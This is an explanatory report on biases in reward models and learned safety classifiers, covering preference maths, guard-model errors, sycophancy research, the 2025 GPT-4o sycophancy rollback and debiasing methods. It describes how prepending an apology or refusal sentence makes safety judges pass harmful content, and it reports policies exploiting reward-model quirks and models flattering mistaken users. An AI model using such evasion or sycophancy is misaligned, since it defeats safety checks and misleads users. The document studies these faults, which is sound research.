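# Reward-model bias and the reliability of learned safety classifiers

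## Reward models, safety classifiers and the meaning of bias

A reward model is trained on comparisons of answers and gives each answer a score that predicts how much people would prefer it. AI developers use these scores to train chat assistants. A safety classifier is any learned system that decides whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. Developers run these classifiers alongside an assistant to stop dangerous requests and replies. Reward models tend to respond to things other than quality, such as an answer's length or confident tone, and safety classifiers have weaknesses that look similar. Fixing these weaknesses in classifiers requires knowing whether the classifiers inherit them from preference training or acquire them independently.

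In one example from *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), a user asks for ten tweets arguing that chemtrails are real, and a chatbot writes them. The researchers made a second copy of the answer, with a one-sentence apology and refusal placed before the same tweets. When shown pairs like this, nine of the eleven language models they tested as judges tended to pick the apologetic copy as safer, even though both contained the same misinformation. Purpose-built classifiers make the same kind of mistake. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) changed verdicts from harmful to unharmful by inserting sentences such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request."

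### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reward models became important through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned raw language models into assistants. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic used RLHF and lists three essential steps: collecting feedback, modelling the preferences in it, and training a language model against the resulting preference model.

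The first step produces preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the preferred one. Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields many pairs at once. A ranking of nine answers contains 36. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists human annotators and a carefully prompted language model, alone or together, as the usual sources of labels.

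In the second step, developers train the reward model, rarely from scratch. Ouyang and colleagues started with a language model they had fine-tuned on example answers. They removed its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into words, and trained the rest to output a single number. The trained network that a reward model or classifier starts from is called its backbone.

The third step trains the policy, the language model that will talk to users. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also penalised the policy for drifting far from its starting point, because a policy optimised hard enough will learn to produce whatever the reward model overvalues. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the preference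 pairs. Both methods produce a preference-trained model.

The second step rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here P is the probability that a rater picks A over B, and r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers, each read together with the prompt. The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and gives one half at z = 0. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the logarithm of the odds that the rater picks A.

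To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss over the whole set of labelled pairs. For one pair it is

loss = −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

where y_w is the answer that the rater preferred (the winner), y_l is the one that the rater rejected (the loser) and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the model puts the winner well above the loser and grows when it ranks them the wrong way round.

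Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 would choose A. If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training pushes on the score gap with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the answer the rater rejected, which is 0.27 if the rater chose A, as expected, and 0.73 if the rater chose B. The loss depends on the scores and the rater's choice, but not on the reason for that choice. If raters choose apologetic answers more often, for whatever reason, scoring apologies higher lowers the loss.

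### Three kinds of safety classifier

The cost model is the model most similar to a reward model. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University built one in *Safe RLHF*. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, which is positive if the answer is harmful and negative if it is harmless. Annotators marked each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and they also ranked the two answers in each pair by harmlessness. The training loss has two parts. The first is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the more harmful answer as the "winner". The second part adds −log σ(s · C) for each answer, where C is the cost score and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The second part ties the sign of the score to the safety label. A reward model trained only on comparisons, by contrast, has no natural zero because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide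 to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, only the gap between rewards matters.

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples to classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta, 2023) introduced this pattern. The model receives a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories violated. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is classified as safe and the answer as unsafe, under the category of criminal planning. Developers who want a graded score can use the probability the model assigns to its first word.

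A safety judge is a general language model used without further training. It receives an instruction, the prompt and one or more answers, and gives its verdict in the reply. The verdict may be a label, a rating or a comparison. In the chemtrail case, the judge had to name the safer of two answers or declare a tie. Comparisons are common in research that ranks assistants by safety, and they resemble the task of the raters who label preference pairs.

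### Misses, false alarms and calibration

A safety classifier can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful item that it passes as safe, and a false alarm is a harmless item that it flags. Researchers often report recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful.

The balance between missing harmful texts and flagging harmless ones varies widely from one guard to the next. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 texts. The four-billion-parameter Qwen Guard missed 16% of the harmful texts but flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard missed 75% of the harmful texts and flagged about a fifth of the harmless ones. These figures need some caution because about 85% of the texts come from a collection that labels a text "unsafe"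 if an automated toxicity scorer gave it more than 0.5, so some of the measured errors are disagreements between the guard and that scorer.

False alarms often come from harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested guards on such prompts in *Safety Reconstructed*, including a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard, a widely used open guard, wrongly flagged 23% of them, compared with about 5% for Llama Guard 3.

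Most classifiers also attach a probability to each verdict. A classifier is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often it is right, so that 95% of the verdicts it gives with 95% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with expected calibration error. They sort verdicts into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of verdicts. If a classifier gave 100 verdicts, all at 95% confidence, and got 80 right, its error would be 15 percentage points.

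Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found them overconfident. Several gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, and even the lowest average calibration errors were high, at 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on answers. On a different set of benchmarks, Lek and colleagues report errors of 13.8% for the more recent Qwen3Guard and 8.8% for their own guard. If a company sends only the uncertain cases to human reviewers, they will never see the mistakes a guard makes with high confidence.

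A well-calibrated reward model can still be biased. Bai and colleagues checked their reward models against the Bradley–Terry prediction and found that those trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. Yet on a separate, hand-written test, their model was confidently wrong about a few similar pairs. In the worst one, a user asked how American presidential elections work, and the model strongly favoured a fluent, detailed but subtly false answer over one that admitted ignorance. A calibration average can hide a pattern like this because overconfidence in polished answers and underconfidence in plain ones can cancel out within the same bin.

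### What counts as a bias

A bias is a directional change in a score or verdict caused by a feature, called the cue, that is irrelevant to the property being judged. The two copies of the chemtrail tweets are a counterfactual pair, meaning two versions of a text that differ, as nearly as possible, only in one cue. If the verdict changes between the two versions, and tends to change in the same direction over many such pairs, the classifier has a bias. The bias may run in an unexpected direction, as when a judge marks answers down for apologising.

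Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the question. A longer set of instructions for making a weapon may be more dangerous because it contains more steps, in which case a classifier's worse score is correct. Length is irrelevant only when the extra words add nothing, which is why Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a language model rephrase answers at greater length while keeping their meaning.

Random label noise is a different problem. Raters often disagree, and the contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Suppose a coin toss decided a quarter of all labels. An answer that raters would really prefer 90% of the time would then win 80% of its comparisons, and one with a true rate of 60% would win 57.5%. The margins shrink, but the better answer still wins most of its comparisons, so with more data the model can recover the order. In an experiment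 in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% of its labels randomly corrupted still scored 0.80 on RewardBench, close to the result with clean labels. The score fell to 0.53, near chance, only when all the labels were random.

A bias that raters share does not average out with more data. Suppose that raters shown two equally good answers pick the apologetic one 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when the apology adds about 0.2 to the reward, which is ln(55/45), and a million more comparisons from the same raters would only make that estimate more precise. Such biases need not be permanent traits of the raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions change a rater's state during labelling and shift the labels systematically.

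A classifier may also flag more content because it follows a stricter policy, which is different from bias, since organisations disagree about what counts as harm. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a classifier with a third label, "controversial", which users can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On the ToxicChat test prompts, the largest version has an F1 score (a combined measure of recall and precision) of 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On the Aegis prompts, it scores 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. The weights are identical in both modes, so the difference comes from how the two test sets define harm. In the benchmark of Harsh and colleagues, counting "controversial" as unsafe instead of safe raised Qwen Guard's recall from 47% to 84% and lowered its precision from 89% to 69%. Because policy alone can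 change error rates this much, a test for bias has to hold the policy and the content fixed and vary the cue.

### Four routes from preference training to a safety verdict

A cost model used as a safety classifier is roughly a reward model with a cut-off, but most guard models have a different origin. None of the 14 that Harsh and colleagues tested started from a reward model. Eleven started from general language models such as Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral-7B, and three from older BERT-type text encoders. Many general language models have gone through preference training before anyone turns them into guards, but this depends on the version, since developers often release a raw network and a chat-trained one under nearly the same name.

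A classifier can be "built on" preference training in four ways. A developer can set a threshold on a reward or cost score and classify each answer by whether it scores above or below it. A developer can also fine-tune the classifier from a preference-trained backbone, whose weights may already carry a bias. The classifier can learn from examples that preference-trained models wrote or labelled. Or a developer can prompt a preference-trained model to act as judge, with no further training.

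Real systems combine these routes. For Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues used internal Llama models to write the answers, some cooperative and some refusing, but had human experts label them. The Qwen team started Qwen3Guard from instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and took many of the labels from a vote among other Qwen models. Feng and colleagues found that an inserted refusal can flip Qwen3Guard's verdicts too. The flips alone cannot show the cause, which could be the backbone, the model-made labels, or a training set in which refusals are almost always harmless.

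## How reward models absorb bias from preference data

In all four routes, the bias comes from the preference labels. A bias can enter those labels because raters favour a cue, or because the cue accompanies something else that they favour. The reward model learns to score the cue higher in both cases, but the remedies differ.

### From a rater's leaning to a reward score

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* sets out the arithmetic for a bias that some of the raters share. Suppose unbiased raters pick answer A over answer B with probability p. A share f of the labels comes from raters who favour a cue in A, and their probability of picking A is higher by δ. Across the whole dataset, A then wins at the rate

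(1 − f) · p + f · (p + δ) = p + fδ

Since the Bradley–Terry score gap is the log-odds of the win rate, a reward model that fits the labels exactly will widen the gap by

Δr = ln[(p + fδ) / (1 − p − fδ)] − ln[p / (1 − p)]

If a fifth of the labels come from biased raters whose choices shift toward answer A by 15 percentage points, A's win rate rises by fδ = 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. For two equally good answers, that is a rise from 0.50 to 0.53. The odds go from 1 to 0.53/0.47, or about 1.13, and the reward gap, measured in log-odds, goes from 0 to 0.12. The same shift has a larger effect when A is already strongly preferred. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 widens the gap by 0.39, because log-odds change faster near certainty.

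An extra 0.12 will rarely change which of two answers scores higher unless their scores were already close, but policy training can amplify its effect. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, a reward gap of Δr multiplies the ideal policy's odds of writing A instead of B by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0.1, a gap of 0.12 more than triples the odds. A classifier that thresholds the reward score would inherit only the original 0.12, while a judge or backbone that has been through policy training may inherit the amplified bias.

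As in the earlier apology example, more labels from the same mix of raters only make the estimate of the shift more precise. With 1,000 independent labels on evenly matched answers, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.6 points, so a three-point shift is hard to distinguish from chance. With 100,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.16 points, and the reward model can fit the shift almost perfectly.

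The shift remains even if every rater works independently. Raters may also share an employer, a schedule and a queue of distressing prompts, which makes their labels correlated, so they contain less information than the same number of independent labels. The usual correction divides the number of labels by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of raters in a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, and 1,000 labels contain about as much information as 48 independent ones. The average shift is still 0.03, but an auditor would struggle to detect it. Checking whether raters agree with one another does not reveal the shift either, since raters with the same leaning agree.

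These numbers are all illustrative. The framework's hypothesis is that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that immediately validate a distressed user. Nobody has shown that this happened in preference labelling, and the evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation. The most direct test would check whether raters' preference for validating answers rises with their exposure to disturbing material, but only AI companies and their contractors hold the necessary records. The algebra, however, applies to any bias that some raters share.

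### Agreement with the user

Researchers have much better evidence that raters favour answers that agree with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) find that even an idealised reward model with unlimited data learns this bias. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and pair each answer that endorses the belief with each one that corrects it. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, it scores agreeing answers higher on average whenever the raters' log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs, are positive.

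Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting votes, because a few strong rejections of bad agreement can outweigh a mild, widespread preference for agreement. Suppose there are ten such pairs. In nine of them, raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time, and in the tenth they reject it 98% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all the comparisons, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, so the learned reward leans towards correction.

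Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with a user who is wrong. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken belief or an unfounded challenge to the first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with the reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers from an ordinary assistant and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made the assistant more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

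Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because a user who holds a misconception may reward an answer that confirms it. Ratings inside a chat product come from the users who wrote the prompts.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which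 had been holding sycophancy in check. The company also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

OpenAI's account establishes that the update included the new signal and that restoring the older model brought back more balanced answers. The rollback reversed every change at once, so it does not show which change caused the problem. OpenAI reports no test of the update without the ratings or of the ratings alone. It also does not explain how it turned ratings of single answers into a reward. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published days earlier, gave the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

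The checks before release fit the idea that many users like agreement. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update. A larger trial with the same kind of user might well have given the same reassuring result.

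### Where reward models depart from their raters

The log-odds formula gives the bias of a reward model that copies its raters exactly. Real ones can depart from human preferences considerably, as Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found when they tested five features:

- length, where the extra words add little or nothing
- structure, meaning lists in place of prose
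- jargon that the question does not call for
- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones

For each feature, the researchers built counterfactual pairs from 100 questions. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove it. Each pair consisted of the two rewritten versions, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged those for vagueness because the questions required knowledge of language-technology research.

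They then ran the pairs through four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. Their first measure, skew, is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with the added feature. The second is the share in which the model disagrees with the human majority. They call this miscalibration, but "disagreement" is clearer because the measure doesn't involve stated probabilities.

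The reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. They preferred the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, which looks neutral, but people chose it only 20.9% of the time. Disagreement exceeded 50% for both jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. The reward models preferred lists 89.5% of the time, but people's preference was roughly similar, and disagreement was only about 15%.

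The reward models favored sycophantic responses about as often as people did, if anything slightly less. Bharadwaj and colleagues prompted three general language models as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and these picked the sycophantic version in about 75–85% of pairs, while people picked it in about half.

The researchers also computed how strongly the presence of a feature correlated with which answer won. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's choices on the same pairs. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's, but the opposite signs are more striking than the ratio. On average, adding one of these features raised the reward and slightly lowered the answer's appeal to people.

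The training data may partly explain the bias. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer had list formatting, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, which corresponds to 0.64 on the reward scale by the log-odds formula. When only one answer had jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to about 0.18. Jargon was therefore a mild advantage in the training data, although it was a clear disadvantage when people saw it in isolation. Labellers may have been rewarding real expertise that accompanies jargon in ordinary answers. But the comparison is limited because isolating a feature makes it more conspicuous, and because the people in the experiment were not the Skywork labellers.

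If the reward models had learned a coincidence, training them on examples that break it should correct them. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. They retrained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, mixing in some ordinary examples for the structure and jargon features. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

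These averages hide large differences between the features. The changes below are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for disagreement.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
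| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The interval for disagreement excludes zero only for vagueness and jargon. For structure and sycophancy, the reward models started at or below the human level, so training them to penalize these features left them below it.

### How little biased data is enough

A correlation between the training data and a reward model's bias does not prove that the data caused the bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested for causation by adding biased examples to the data. They first took UltraFeedback, a preference dataset in which GPT-4 had scored the answers, and removed every example with the format under study, either bold text or lists. They trained a reward model on the remaining data, starting from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. They then repeated the training with a small number of extra pairs, in which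 the preferred answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same answer without it.

The researchers tested each reward model on 200 counterfactual pairs per format, where an unbiased model would prefer the formatted version about half the time. Without planted pairs, the reward model preferred lists 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when planted pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, the same proportions raised the preference rate from 57.5% to 61% and then to 88%. The dataset had about 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed any, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs.

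The percentage makes the result look more alarming than it should. After the clean-up, only the planted pairs gave any information about the format, and the formatted answer won in all of them. A win rate of 100% corresponds to infinite log-odds, so the loss keeps falling as the bonus for the format grows, and the bonus stops growing only when training ends. In an ordinary dataset, plain answers sometimes beat formatted ones, so 500 one-sided pairs should have a smaller effect. The experiment is better evidence about rare cues, which may appear in only a few hundred pairs where the answer with the cue happens to win every time or lose every time. An apology followed by harmful content could be such a cue.

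A reward model whose preference data contained no bold text still preferred bold text in 57.5% of 200 pairs. This may be chance, since the standard error is about 3.5 points, or it may come from values inherited from the backbone.

Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against the biased reward models. The policies used more bold text and lists than before, and the increase was larger when the policy kept generating new answers for the reward model to score than when it learned from a fixed batch. Even training against the reward model without planted pairs made a Llama 3 chat model use both formats more.

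### Shortcuts peculiar to one dataset

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted. They trained 25 copies of a small reward model on different subsets of the same data, so that each preference pair was included in training for 20 copies and left out for five. For each pair, they compared the average probability that the two groups of copies gave to the answer the user had preferred. A large difference means that the reward models had memorised the pair, because they could get it right only if they had trained on it. The researchers then used 84 features of the answers, along with information about the users, to predict which pairs would be memorised.

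One of their two datasets was PRISM, in which about 1,400 people from 38 countries rated answers from 21 language models. The best predictor of memorisation in PRISM was which model had written each answer. The reward models never saw the language models' names, but they could pick up each model's style, and they gave consistently higher scores to the models that users liked. When a user preferred an answer from an unpopular model, the reward models usually got the pair wrong unless they had memorised it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests newer reward models for similar sensitivity to the style of particular model families.

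In the second dataset, Community Alignment, all the answers came from one Llama model, so the reward models could not use this shortcut. Instead, they poorly predicted the choices of users with at most a secondary education, unless they had trained on data from those users. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. But unlike the others, almost all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, which the dataset's creators ran to include more people with less schooling. The reward models had evidently learned something specific to this group from its prompts and choices, though the study does not identify what.

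The reward models also handled unseen pairs well when the user had preferred the longer answer, but had to memorise pairs in which the user had preferred the shorter one. They did well on pairs in which the preferred answer complied with the request and poorly on those in which it refused.

A bias toward compliance is the opposite of the apology bias in safety judges, probably because the prompts differ. People seldom want a refusal in ordinary conversation, but safety datasets contain many requests that an assistant should refuse. *UNMASK* (2026) automatically searched for shortcuts in the safety portion of RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark for reward models, and found that apologetic refusal wording predicted the label with perfect precision and an odds ratio of 161. A reward model could do well on these safety items by rewarding apologies without recognising harm.

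Verhoeven and colleagues say that their findings on memorisation are associations. They trained for three passes through the data although accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one, and the extra passes probably produced more memorisation than a developer would normally get. Their main reward model had only a billion parameters, but a partial repeat with three billion led to the same conclusions.

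### Real preferences and coincidences need different remedies

Length shows how easily the two sources of bias can be confused. Raters apparently want the content that longer answers usually bring, but the reward model learned to give higher scores for length itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a rule favouring the longer answer would reproduce about 57% of the human labels in both PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. This could be mistaken for a human preference for length, but when Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened answers without adding substance, people chose the longer version only a third of the time.

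Correcting a coincidence of this kind requires different pairs, which the same raters can label. This is why counterfactual pairs worked for jargon and vagueness. Another option is to train on ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the cue. The target probability for a tie is one half, so the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the two scores are equal and the cue adds nothing to the score. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) develops a way to choose the most useful ties. It builds on an analysis that traces reliance on a cue to how far the cue favours one side of the training pairs on average and how closely it tracks real quality.

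Removing the affected examples is cruder. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair that contained bold text or a list, they lost 57% of their data. The resulting reward model had almost no preference for either format, but its score on the safety part of RewardBench fell from 83.1 to 75.5. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that balancing a dataset by length also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people want the longer answer.

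None of these methods removes a preference that raters really hold. If raters like being agreed with, they will label new counterfactual pairs with the same bias. A developer can instead change what raters are asked. The format bias in UltraFeedback was relatively weak, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be because GPT-4 scored truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following separately before the scores were combined. Replacing human raters with a language model is riskier because it can introduce new biases. In the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, GPT-4's labels favoured emojis and links, while human labels did not.

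The developer can also overrule the raters by penalizing agreement with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such penalty that stops policy training from making a model more sycophantic. They have not tested this penalty in training, and it depends on a reliable detector of agreement, which is a learned classifier that a policy could learn to fool.

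## Biases that remain in current reward models, and attempts to remove them

Developers of recent reward models know about length bias and curate their training data to prevent it. *One Bias After Another* tested how well this has worked in five public reward models. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, trained with the same pipeline on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The Llama version led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth model, from the research institute AllenAI, is also built on Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on the DeBERTa text encoder, with no special training against length bias.

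### Length, hedging and agreement

The length test used school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The language model then expanded each correct solution, to an average of 477 words, without changing its answer. A reward model with no length bias should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is short or long.

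None of the five did. The first two columns of figures below give the percentage of problems on which each reward model ranked the correct solution first. The other two columns come from tests of hedging and of agreement with the user.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Sides with a mistaken user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
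| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 |

DeBERTa performed at chance on the short solutions, so its 83.7% on the long ones reflects their length. The four newer models have the opposite problem and often score a wrong answer above a long correct one. A reward model can reasonably penalize padding, which people also dislike, but the penalty shouldn't be large enough to rank a wrong answer above a correct one.

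On the mathematics test, which holds correctness fixed, the newer models' rewards fall as answers get longer. On RewardBench 2, their rewards still rise with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, but those correlations also reflect differences in quality.

For the hedging test, the researchers took questions from four benchmarks and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. When they hedged only the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. A wrong answer should score higher when hedged, because the warning is useful. But when the Skywork Llama model compared two copies of the same wrong answer, it preferred the hedged copy only 0.7% of the time in mathematics and at most 10% of the time on the other benchmarks.

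The agreement test included only questions that the reward model answered correctly without help. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. The AllenAI model had an especially strong bias towards the user's answer, favouring it 99.6% of the time when the user was right and 58.3% of the time when the user was wrong.

The order of the options also mattered. DeBERTa was more accurate when the correct option came last, and the other four models were more accurate when it came first. When the options were listed in a sentence, the Skywork Llama model's accuracy in mathematics differed by 24 points between the first and last positions, but its accuracy on a mixed set of reasoning tasks didn't differ.

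Finally, the researchers tested whether reward models give higher rewards to text in the style of particular language models. They used ten language models to measure how predictable each of 4,800 answers was, then compared each model's figure with the median of the other nine. An answer that is unusually predictable to one model resembles that model's own writing. The correlation between this resemblance and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models tended to score text higher when it resembled the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The highest correlation corresponds to about 14% of the variance in reward ranks.

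Quality could explain some of this, because good answers may be more predictable to a capable model. But it's harder to explain the Llama 2 7B results that way, because the three Skywork models gave lower rewards to text in its style, while DeBERTa gave higher ones.

### Projecting a cue out of the hidden state

The same researchers tried to remove these biases without retraining. A reward model's final layer, the reward head, computes the score from a long list of numbers called the hidden state. If a cue such as hedging shifts the hidden state in a consistent direction, one can remove that direction from the hidden state before computing the score.

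The procedure starts with pairs of texts that differ in the cue. For each text, the researchers record the hidden state h at the last token (a token is a word or part of one). They average the hidden states of the texts with the cue to get m₁, and of those without it to get m₀. The difference between these averages, scaled to length 1, gives the cue's direction:

p = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

For any new answer, p · h measures how far its hidden state extends in this direction. The correction subtracts that component:

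h′ = h − α (p · h) p

With α = 1, nothing remains along p. This operation is called null-space projection. To remove several cues at once, the researchers first make the cues' directions perpendicular to one another.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, with m₁ = (5, 6) and m₀ = (2, 2). The difference m₁ − m₀ is (3, 4), which has length 5, so p = (0.6, 0.8). Let the reward head compute twice the first number plus the second. A concise correct answer A has hidden state (3, −1) and a padded wrong answer B has (4, 2), so B gets a higher reward (10) than A (5).

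For A, p · h = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1. Subtracting 1 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (2.4, −1.8), which has a reward of 3. For B, p · h = 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, and subtracting 4 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.6, −1.2), which has a reward of 2. A now has the higher reward. B had the higher reward before the subtraction only because it had a larger component in the direction of the cue.

In the real reward models, this correction worked best for hedging, reducing the average accuracy loss from 22.6 points to slightly below zero. On most benchmarks, the corrected reward models still preferred a plain answer when they had ranked the correct answer first, and a hedged one when they had not. The length correction raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on long correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%, but the Skywork Llama model's only from 67.7% to 69.8%. DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6% because it could barely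 recognise correct mathematics without the length cue.

The linear correction worked less well for answer order. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, it reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four answer positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, while the figure for the Skywork Llama model went from 7.6 to 7.7. The researchers count position among the biases that a linear correction can handle, but this is mainly true of DeBERTa, the oldest model.

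A full projection can also remove useful information. In another test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how closely the label a reward model preferred matched its actual accuracy. Full projection raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama. A half-strength projection left Skywork Llama's correlation at 0.35.

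The corrections did little harm to general performance. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any correction and 69.3% with all of them combined. The researchers' statistical test rules out a loss of more than five points, but that is a lenient margin, since about five points separate the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

### Why agreement resists the correction

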